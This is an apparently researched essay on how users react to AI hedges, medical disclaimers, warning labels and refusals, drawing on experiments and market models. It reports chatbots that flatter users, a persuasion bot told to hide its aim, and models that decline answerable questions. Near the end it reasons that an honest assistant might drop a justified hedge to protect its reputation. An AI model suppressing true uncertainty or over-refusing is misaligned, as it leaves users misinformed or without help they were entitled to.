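In 368,644 of the exchanges, the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. A language model labeled each of these messages "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on. About 71% of the messages were labeled "accepting".

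Users checked or challenged answers with uncertain wording only slightly more often than answers without it. After adjusting for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after a hedged answer, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. So if 100 users checked for every 700 who carried on after a plain answer, about 110 would check for every 700 who carried on after a hedged one. The gap between checking and challenging was wider in technical help, where hedged answers drew slightly more checks (1.08) but fewer challenges (0.86). The answer features that Biswas and Lin measured predicted the user's next move little better than chance, scoring 0.55 where guessing would score 0.5.

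These small ratios don't mean that people ignore hedges. A user who checked the carrier's website and returned satisfied would count as accepting, and one who left to look something up and never came back isn't in the data. The messages don't show what anyone believed. The comparison also can't show that hedges cause checking, since assistants may hedge more on questions where people would have checked the answer anyway. Biswas and Lin followed conversations, typically one to three exchanges long, so they couldn't see whether one person's habits changed over months. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the language model's checking and challenging labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

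The checking visible in the saved records was also a poor way for users to find out whether an answer was right, because they were asking the same assistant that had just given it. An assistant that has the wrong limit for lithium batteries may well confirm that limit when asked again. Users seldom had a linked source to check instead. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The records may lack some links that users saw on screen.

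Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14% of the conversations about technical help and 5% of those about writing. But questioning one answer did little to make users question the next. Repeated questioning mostly reflected differences between conversations, so there is little sign that people become steadily more watchful as a conversation goes on.

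### What different kinds of feedback teach

After a month with an assistant, a user may have only a general impression that it is usually right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested the effect of a similar summary. In the study, 1,224 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each time, they made a guess, saw a model's prediction and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After 20 predictions, they learned the model's overall accuracy, which was 55% for some groups and 95% for others, but not which predictions had been right. The model's stated confidence was always between 50% and 80% for half the participants and between 80% and 100% for the rest.

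All the models gave the same answers to the next 20 questions. When people disagreed with the model, those who had seen the higher score were much more likely to switch to its answer (a difference of 0.75 standard deviations). Higher stated confidence made people rate the predictions as more likely to be right but had no detectable effect on how often people followed the predictions.

Rechkemmer and Yin were concerned that people who have seen a model's record may then ignore its confidence, even when that confidence is informative. However, they compared models that expressed higher or lower confidence throughout. Someone who knows how often a model is right has good reason to disregard its general level of confidence. She still needs to learn whether its more confident answers are right more often than its other ones, and she can't learn that from an overall score. The scores in their study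 were also misleading, since every model got 80% of the later questions right.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), feedback on each decision helped only people who had a good aid. Eighty students judged from the length of some bars whether simulated products were faulty. One group's aid was right 90% of the time and the other's 70%. Everyone practised with feedback, and then half of each group kept receiving it for 200 more decisions.

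The researchers reported how well people separated faulty products from sound ones. Assuming no bias towards either answer, their scores correspond to about 81% accuracy without an aid. With the good aid, accuracy was about 84% without continued feedback and 89% with it. With the poor aid, it was about 79% either way, so these students would have done better to ignore the aid, but they did not learn to do so from 200 results. On average, feedback made people follow the aids more but did not change how much they said they trusted the aids.

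Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should give its advice some weight. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people learn to correct for an adviser's faults. If users treat hedges the same way, feedback will help them benefit from informative hedges but may not stop them acting on poor ones.

A designer could also build a system that encourages people to check at the right times. Doula and colleagues (2026) treat the use of an AI as a repeated game in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. In each round, the interface signals how uncertain the AI is, the user accepts the answer or verifies it, and the consequences affect how she responds to that signal next time. They use this framework to describe "near-separating" patterns of reliance, in which users mostly verify after one signal and mostly accept after another.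 In such a pattern, the seller would check nearly all the hedged answers and accept nearly all the plain ones.

In a pilot study with 180 people, the mechanism led participants to verify more and to accept far fewer wrong answers without checking. Arghal and colleagues point out that this framework covers how a fixed signalling rule affects users, whereas the agent in the Confidence Game chooses its own signals.

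The pilot suggests that a system's design can get people to check more. However, someone who verified every answer would also accept fewer wrong ones, so these two results don't establish that participants learned to treat different signals differently. A product could give everyday users some of the feedback they lack by checking a random sample of its own answers, both hedged and unhedged, and showing how often each kind was wrong.

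### How long a bad experience lasts

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, measured how quickly people regain trust in an AI after it makes confident mistakes. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result.

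The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with at least 70% confidence. The AI then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that had seen no such errors.

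A follow-up varied the number of confident errors people saw. One error made no reliable difference to their bets, but three did. People who saw nine errors judged only 72% of the answers correctly up to question 40. After that, they judged 84% correctly, but their average bet hardly rose, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such errors. They had largely relearned how to read the AI's confidence but were still reluctant to bet on it.

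Needless doubt also reduced earnings. Another group saw the assistant give five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets suffered much less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they afterwards earned only 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for the group that saw neither. An assistant that hedges correct answers may therefore leave its users with worse results even if they don't lose much trust in it.

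Some of this caution was reasonable. Until the five errors, high confidence had always meant a right answer, and nobody told participants that the fault was temporary. The recovery was also slow only in number of questions, since the average session lasted less than seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and the gaps between uses might soften strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

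Longer studies have looked at other kinds of AI advice. Chen and Sadeh (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool to plan their schedules, and tested how showing uncertainty in more or less detail affected their trust over time. The drivers' experiences varied so much that the researchers advise setting expectations for each user instead of relying on one general design. Earnings are also ambiguous feedback, because a driver who follows the tool never learns what another schedule would have earned.

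In a doctoral thesis based on simple decisions by lay users, Zhang found that people were especially likely to rely too much on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. So repeated use doesn't necessarily make people better judges of an AI, and it may lead them to drop checks they still need.

### Where outcomes come quickly and where they are rare

Arithmetic comes closest to the laboratory conditions, because a user can redo a sum in seconds and check plain answers as easily as hedged ones. Code is nearly as good when it fails visibly. When a program crashes, the user returns to the assistant within a minute, which may be one reason technical conversations contain so much scrutiny. But a program that rounds a tax payment the wrong way can run for a year before anyone notices, so even programmers see a biased sample of results.

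Health questions give much poorer feedback. Many minor complaints clear up whatever the assistant advised, which makes bad advice look good. In law, a badly drafted clause may not matter unless there is a dispute. The outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known, but a single outcome reveals little about whether the stated probability was right. A user would need to know the outcomes of about two dozen forecasts that an assistant called "90% likely" to discover that such forecasts come true only 70% of the time.

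Sometimes the decision itself hides the result, as when a college turns down an applicant and never learns how that student would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. Once participants learned the model's overall accuracy, accuracy mattered most and agreement no longer did. Relying on agreement is reasonable if people's confident answers are usually right. Otherwise it leads them to favour a model that shares their mistakes over one that could correct them.

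If people learn to correct for steady biases, programmers should adjust to an assistant's habits fairly quickly, while people with medical questions should keep roughly the beliefs they started with. Research on alarms suggests that a needless warning loses credibility only if someone finds out it was needless. Hedges should therefore lose their force soonest on code, where users quickly see that the hedged line works. On medical questions, people may keep heeding needless hedges longer, much as the sonar participants who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate went along with its false alarms.

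If users take wording at face value, they should do so most in health and law, where they have little else to go on, and unhedged wrong answers would then do the most damage there. Economists would also expect wording to be least reliable in these fields, because a speaker whose errors are never discovered can mislead people without losing reputation.

However, most people take all these questions to the same assistant. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may know an AI's general record but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. In one of the betting experiments, confident errors about maths or trivia also lowered people's bets on the other subject, by a little over half as much as on the subject with the errors. Discounting of hedges may spread between subjects in the same way. A programmer who has correctly learned that "this may need adjusting"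 means little in answers about code could give it as little weight in an answer about a drug dose, where she may never see a result that corrects her.

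## What fixed disclaimers and frequent refusals do to the answers around them

A disclaimer on every answer can't show users which answers to doubt. At most it can lower their trust in all of them, and in experiments fixed disclaimers usually change little. If an assistant declines only when it doesn't know, users have reason to put more trust in the answers it does give. In experiments, though, people don't seem to trust an assistant's answers more because it sometimes refuses.

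### What a constant warning can still do

Lowering a user's trust in every answer is sometimes useful. For the seller with the more expensive stock, a missed error costs 15 units. If she can't tell which of her assistant's 100 answers are more likely to be wrong, checking them all costs 300 and trusting them all costs 330, so a reminder that got her to check would save her 30. The original seller, for whom an error costs 10, would lose 80 by following the same reminder. Even the seller who benefits needs the reminder only once, so repeating it under every answer adds nothing.

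Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed reminder that may have helped. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate by eye how many objects were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the assistant might not know the full context. Another group saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and another saw advice that left out the final answer.

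On the logic questions, only one of the three changes, the reminder, made people better at taking good advice and rejecting bad advice. The reminder came with all the advice, so it can't have shown them which advice was bad. It may have led them to go back to the question and test the argument themselves. People have less to test when they look at a photograph of a jar, and in that task the reminder only made them follow the advice less. The improvement on the logic questions was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

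Participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues suspect that its effect would fade with longer use, and research on computer security supports them. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings over five working days while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention fell with repetition and recovered at least partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less. Both effects were weaker when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A new design each day might keep the seller reading the advice about the carrier, but she would still have no reason to follow it more for one answer than for another.

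Disclaimers have weak effects even on people who haven't had time to get used to them. *But it sounded confident* tested chatbot advice on medical scenarios and found that disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with whether people said they would seek a second opinion. For a rash, a disclaimer made people no more willing to ask someone else.

Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can backfire because people take it as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The evidence for backfiring comes from written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The ratings are inconclusive. Participants scored the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold type and at 3.12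 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The idea is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment with real chatbot answers.

### Fewer disclaimers but plenty of referrals

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

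An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "Consult your doctor" did not count. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Few people would think drug interactions so much less dangerous, so users could hardly have judged risk by those disclaimers. Models that interpreted medical images did somewhat better, adding disclaimers more often to high-risk images than to low-risk ones.

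In a newer and larger count, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 11% of the answers included a statement that the model wasn't qualified, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. That share was 95% when the question came from a patient or a relative. An AI judge produced these figures. Human coders found a referral in 74% of a sample of 200 answers, compared with the judge's 85%.

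Whether a user sees the "not a doctor" line depends mostly on which model she uses. Twenty-one of the models included it in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. Flathers and colleagues call the line "a house style rather than a property of the question". Someone who moved from Qwen 3.5 Plus to the newer Qwen 3.8 Max would see it in only 1.9% of answers, even though her questions were as risky as before.

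Such counts also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added the line to 13% of its answers in the newer study, far below the 80.7% that Sharma and colleagues found for mental health. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's replies about X-rays of children's hips, while Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's replies about mammograms. The decline may well be real, but the fall from 26% to 1% does not measure what all users see.

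Referrals are nearly universal, but they vary in strength. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Two human raters had judged that online advice was enough as a first step for a third of the questions, yet three of the models usually gave an explicit referral for these too. All four used more urgent wording for more urgent cases. A patient could learn to ignore "see a doctor" and still act on "go to the emergency department now", if she still reads the last paragraph of the answer.

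Urgent wording indicates how serious the illness may be, which is different from how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* looked for a link between disclaimers and harmful advice in ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful.

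Removing a fixed disclaimer that a user no longer reads can't change how she treats the answer above it, and it might help if she then notices a rarer caution elsewhere. Many answers contain these more useful cautions. Of 541 answers in Flathers and colleagues' collection that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 included a dependence warning, a time limit or a statement that the drug isn't a first choice. A reader can act on such a caution because it concerns one drug and gives a reason.

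New users stand to lose more when disclaimers are dropped, since they don't yet know how often an assistant is wrong. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, who thinks that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use. His research suggests that people already trust AI too much on health questions. But users lose only whatever effect the disclaimers had, and disclaimers had no effect when someone wanted a second opinion about a rash. None of these studies measured what users did after a familiar disclaimer was removed.

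### Whether content or timing makes a warning work

Governments now require some fixed labels. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults. Each talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and its orders to conceal its aim.

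| What participants saw | Rise in support for the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the people who saw the AI label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it contained no new information. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group also knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of them remembered a label that had never been there. The instructions, which did contain new information, halved the chatbot's influence.

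That reduction isn't the same as better judgement. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and people who discount everything it says will discount its sound arguments along with its poor ones. The disclosure identified the direction of the bias, which users need to know to correct for it, but couldn't identify which claims to doubt.

Warning people about a chatbot's fault doesn't always work so well. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their conduct as reasonable whatever they had done. The researchers recruited 2,800 people and analysed data from 2,610. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when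 they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner again had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effects of 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these banners did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right or more willing to make amends.

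Ibrahim and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they conclude that the labels changed opinions of the chatbot but not its influence. The labels could have had a small effect on influence, though they clearly didn't remove it. The stronger banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the significant 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding.

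In the British study, showing people the chatbot's instructions worked, while the AI label failed. The difference must come from the content, because both appeared on a card before the conversation and both groups had a banner during it. It's harder to say why the warning about flattery had less effect than the instructions. That banner was on screen throughout, but it described something the chatbot "may" do, while the British participants saw what their chatbot had been instructed to do. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about a policy than praise of themselves.

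A warning can also appear only when something in the conversation triggers it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried this with 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude. For two weeks, a browser extension had a second AI review every exchange for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. The extension recorded the problems without showing them for the first week, then began marking the replies and explaining the concern to anyone who clicked.

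Forty-four of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. After a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden. This difference could be due to chance, and the study had no control group. Challenges and corrections became more common (6.2%, up from 2.4%), but requests for sources became rarer.

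Because only some responses carried warnings, users could also take a missing warning as a sign that a response was sound. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and people reported seeking other viewpoints less often during the week with visible warnings. That trust is justified only if the detector is reliable. In a test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on whether a conversation had any problem, slightly more often than an independent human did. Users who relax when they see no warning could still miss many problems.

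The warnings were also frequent. The tool flagged 44% of replies in the second week. Over the whole study, it flagged 69% of replies in conversations about physical health, nearly always because someone was relying on the chatbot for medical or legal judgement. A person who mostly asks about her health therefore sees these triggered warnings almost as often as she would see a fixed disclaimer.

The British experiment and the one on flattery both kept the warning's timing fixed and changed only its content. More specific content halved the chatbot's influence in the British experiment but made no reliable difference in the flattery one, so being specific can make a warning work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Both experiments covered only a single conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to their disclosure too. None of the three studies kept the wording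 the same and changed only when it appeared, so the effect of timing remains unknown.

### What a refusal should tell the user

Suppose the seller's assistant declines the 30 questions on which it has a weak basis. The 70 answers it gives are then right 90% of the time, up from 78%, so she can leave them unchecked and lose 70 units to errors. If she can look up each declined question for 3 units, her total is 160, the same as with well-placed hedges. But a refusal gives her no draft answer to check. If searching from scratch costs 5 units, her total rises to 220, the same as with an assistant that never hedged.

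The answers she gets are more reliable only if the refusals reflect what the assistant knows. If it declined 30 questions at random, 22% of the others would still be wrong. She would lose 154 units to errors and 90 to looking things up, a total of 244, which is worse than with no refusals. A developer's ban on certain subjects has much the same effect if the assistant knows those subjects as well as any other. Some models also refuse far too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the lowest rate of invented answers but declined 57% of the questions it could have answered.

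### How people reacted to refusals

Nahar and colleagues tested whether refusals make people trust an AI's remaining answers more. They showed 599 Americans 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each followed by an AI's reply. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the true answers and, at the researchers' request, the false ones. One group got nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two other groups got two refusals, and another two got four, with the remaining answers split evenly between true and false. At each refusal frequency, one group saw only a statement that the AI couldn't answer, and the other also saw a reason, either too little or conflicting information.

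People were most satisfied with true answers, which scored about 0.75 points above false ones on a five-point scale. They were least satisfied with refusals, which scored nearly two points below the average for true and false answers combined. People preferred false answers to refusals even though they had some doubts about them, rating their accuracy about 0.8 points lower than that of true answers. If the people who rate answers for training have the same preference, they will reward guessing.

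Explaining refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare. When people got two refusals, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When they got four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been chance. People who got two explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied on average across all 18 replies than people who got no refusals (3.21 against 3.38).

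The refusals annoyed people, but those who got them were as satisfied with the other answers as the group that got none, and on average they rated the AI as a whole about as highly. People who strongly disliked uncertainty, however, preferred the AI that never refused, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Refusals also did not make the other answers more credible. People rated the accuracy of true and false answers about the same in all five groups, and thought the AI was equally confident in them. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people took a refusal as a sign of doubt about that one question and did not infer that the AI was careful about when to answer.

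In this experiment, that inference would have been wrong. The researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, so the AI didn't decline the ones it was most likely to get wrong, and half of its remaining answers were false in every group. A participant who noticed some of the false answers had good reason not to think the AI was cautious. The random order also weakened the test. With two refusals, about a third of the answers on average came before the first one, when participants couldn't yet know that the AI ever refused. With four, about a fifth did. The result doesn't show how people would treat an assistant whose refusals removed its worst answers.

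Earlier research focused on how to word a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full compliance. People liked full compliance best, but preferred an explained refusal to a flat one.

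They also reacted better to partial compliance, where the assistant gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on, without saying so, than to a flat refusal. This may be a good way to handle a dangerous request, but it is worse than a refusal for a user trying to work out what the assistant knows, because she can't tell whether the assistant is being vague on purpose or doesn't know any more.

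People at work can value an honest "I don't know". *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes how people used a policy and development research assistant that declined to answer when its sources didn't support an answer. Users generally welcomed this in high-stakes work, and some took it as a prompt to rephrase their question. But one warned that if the assistant declined too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Switching is often the right response for the user, though it means the developer loses a customer.

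*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that declining to give bad advice improves decisions only if users stay receptive to the advice they do get. It also distinguishes what users are told about a system's policy on declining from what they experience. Nahar and colleagues' participants were told nothing about a policy and saw no evidence of a sensible one. The seller might trust the other 70 answers more if she believed that her assistant declined only when it had a weak basis for answering.

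## Whether an honest assistant can still be believed

A user's experience with one assistant can mislead her about another. Suppose the seller spends a year with the blurred assistant, which hedges 80 of every 100 answers, and then switches to a careful one that hedges only the 30 with a weak basis. Half of those 30 are wrong, so she should check them all. But she has learned that only a quarter of hedged answers are wrong, which is below the 30% at which checking is worthwhile for her, so she ignores the new hedges too. She loses 220 units over 100 questions, instead of the 160 she would have lost by checking the hedged answers.

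Her habit makes sense if most assistants resemble the old one. If she heeds the hedges of an assistant she knows nothing about, she gains 60 units if it is careful and loses 40 if it blurs, so heeding them is worthwhile only if the chance that it is careful is above 40%. If only one assistant in five is careful, she is right to ignore a new assistant's hedges, even though this means she will miss a careful one's warnings.

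### What would tell the two apart

The seller could learn a good deal about which assistant she has by counting plain and hedged answers, without looking anything up. The careful assistant gives 70 plain answers in 100 and the blurred one gives 20, so each plain answer multiplies the odds that she has a careful assistant by 3.5, and each hedged answer multiplies them by 0.375. If she starts by thinking the chance is one in five, ten answers, three of them hedged, should make her almost 99% sure.

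The user can't tell from the number of hedges whether an assistant hedged 30 answers at random. She has to check whether some of the hedged answers were right. They are wrong 50% of the time if the assistant is careful and 22% of the time if it hedges at random. If she starts again from a one-in-five chance that the assistant is careful, finding one hedged answer wrong raises that chance to 36%, and finding it right lowers the chance to 14%. A 36% chance is enough for her to start heeding the hedges, because heeding a random hedger wastes only 24 units.

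A user can collect the evidence she needs with little effort, but she won't do so if she has stopped checking hedged answers or no longer notices the hedges.

### Whether distrust spreads from one system to another

Aviation psychologists have studied a similar problem in cockpits, where a pilot may have several automated aids of differing reliability. In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, Keller and Rice (2010) had people do a tracking task while watching several gauges, each with its own aid. People treated a perfect aid much like an unreliable one when the two were used together, a pattern Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. A later simulated-flight study, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), applied the idea to how false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance.

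Distrust of one part of a system doesn't always spread to the rest. Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant and found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component in the plant.

If assistants work the same way, users' trust in a new one depends largely on whether they see it as separate from those they have already used. A new model in the same window under the same name probably inherits its predecessor's reputation, even if its developer has completely changed how it hedges. A rival company's product might get a fresh start, or users might judge all chatbots as a group.

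None of these experiments used a language model's hedges, and no study seems to have directly tested whether people who learn to ignore one assistant's hedges also ignore another's. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a single AI's confidence became accurate again after a period of inaccuracy, and people stayed cautious for dozens of rounds.

### A market in which buyers can't judge quality

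The seller's decision about a new assistant depends on how common she thinks careful ones are, and people seem to be poor at estimating that. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people in a simulated market. The idea comes from the economist George Akerlof, who argued in 1970 that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale.

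Participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Everyone learned immediately whether each decision was correct, but the systems were replaced every round, so participants could learn only how common lemons were.

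Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. The table gives the results for both groups, including some figures calculated from the published data.

| Share of lemons | Decisions handed to an AI | Chance that a high label means a good system | Extra correct decisions in ten, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
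| 30% | 60% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 48% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 33% | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. People who saw only names should therefore have handed over every decision when 30% of the systems were lemons, and none when 90% were. They did hand over fewer decisions when lemons were more common, but their behaviour changed much less than it should have. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common, and their estimates did not improve significantly with experience.

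The labels did not change how often people used an AI, but they helped people choose better ones. The same honest label was less useful when more of the AIs were low-quality, just as a hedge is less useful when more of the assistants that use it do so carelessly.

A last group of 30 people faced 90% lemons but could identify the good system with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they would have by handing over all of them. So people don't always act on reliable information about quality. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence and a wish to stay in control as possible reasons.

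The experiment concerned the quality of whole systems, not hedges. The labels were also true by design, whereas an assistant has to vouch for its own hedges. But if the result carries over to hedges, users may keep expecting careless hedging long after most developers have fixed it. Unlike these participants, though, a real user can stay with one assistant and learn about it.

The experiment also did not test Akerlof's prediction that good sellers withdraw, because prices were fixed. The equivalent for assistants would be a developer that pays to improve where its assistant hedges, attracts no extra users because nobody can see the difference, and stops paying.

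### Exaggerating to offset the discount

An assistant that expects users to discount its words could choose stronger ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this approach in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They used data from thousands of interactions to model how people combine an AI's advice with their own judgement, then worked out what confidence the AI should state to get the best final decisions. This meant presenting the AI as more confident than it was. In tests with hundreds of people on four tasks, the adjusted advice improved people's final judgements.

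The researchers inflated confidence, and an honest hedger would have to inflate doubt by the same method. Suppose users have learned to halve every stated chance of error, so the assistant doubles its figures. When the true chance is 20%, it states 40%, and these users correctly infer 20%. A new user who takes the figure at face value believes the chance is 40%. If she has the seller's costs, she then spends 3 units checking an answer when leaving it unchecked would have cost her only 2 on average.

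The assistant also runs out of scale once the true chance of error passes 50%.

Exaggerating doubt to offset users' discounting also reinforces the discounting. Users who keep track will find that answers marked as 40% likely to be wrong are wrong only 20% of the time, which gives them more reason to halve any doubt an assistant states. They will do the same with the next honest assistant, and if they begin to discount more heavily, the exaggeration will have to grow too.

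Vodrahalli and colleagues' approach is therefore safest where a designer can keep measuring how a particular group of people responds. A public assistant has no single discount to offset, because some of its users believe every word and others no longer read the caveats.

### Dropping true hedges to protect a reputation

An honest assistant might leave out a hedge it has good reason to give, to avoid looking like an assistant that hedges carelessly. Stephen Morris analysed this temptation in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, an adviser has private information about a decision. A good adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker, while a biased one always pushes in one direction. The decision-maker doesn't know which kind she has, but she later learns the truth and uses it to judge the adviser before asking for advice again.

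When a good adviser's honest information favours what a biased adviser would have recommended anyway, reporting it makes him look biased, and the decision-maker will pay less attention to him next time. He may therefore lie, even though he cares only about the quality of her decisions. Morris proved that if future decisions matter enough, the advice conveys no information.

For hedges, the careless assistant plays the part of the biased adviser. Suppose the seller thinks her new assistant is equally likely to be careful or blurred. She gets one answer and learns whether it was right. With the error rates from the earlier example, the chance that the assistant is careful should then be:

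| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20% | 43% |
| Plain | 78% | 78% |

The assistant loses some credibility even when it hedges a wrong answer, because the blurred assistant also hedges nearly all its wrong answers. A plain answer raises the assistant's credibility whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose the careful assistant has a shaky answer. If it leaves out the hedge, the seller loses 2 units on average, since she saves a 3-unit check but faces an expected loss of 5. If it hedges and the answer turns out right, her belief falls to 20%, below the 40% at which heeding hedges is worthwhile, and she stops heeding hedges that could have saved her 60 units over the next 100 questions. An assistant that cared only about her interests might well leave out the hedge and accept the 2-unit loss.

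Careful assistants can drop fixed disclaimers with little loss of information. But if they regularly drop true hedges too, users lose the information they needed about which answers are shaky, and the absence of a hedge becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is solid.

The same example suggests that a careful assistant gains little by suppressing a hedge if users see enough of its answers. One hedge hurts its reputation, but 70 of its 100 answers are plain, and each of those helps. Ten answers are usually enough to show that it is careful. It has the most to gain from suppressing a hedge when users judge it on its first reply or two, or when careless assistants hedge only slightly more often than careful ones.

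This can happen without any assistant planning it. A developer that hears many complaints about needless caveats might train its next model to hedge less, and in doing so remove the hedges that reflect real uncertainty along with the needless ones.

### What the developers' rules ask for

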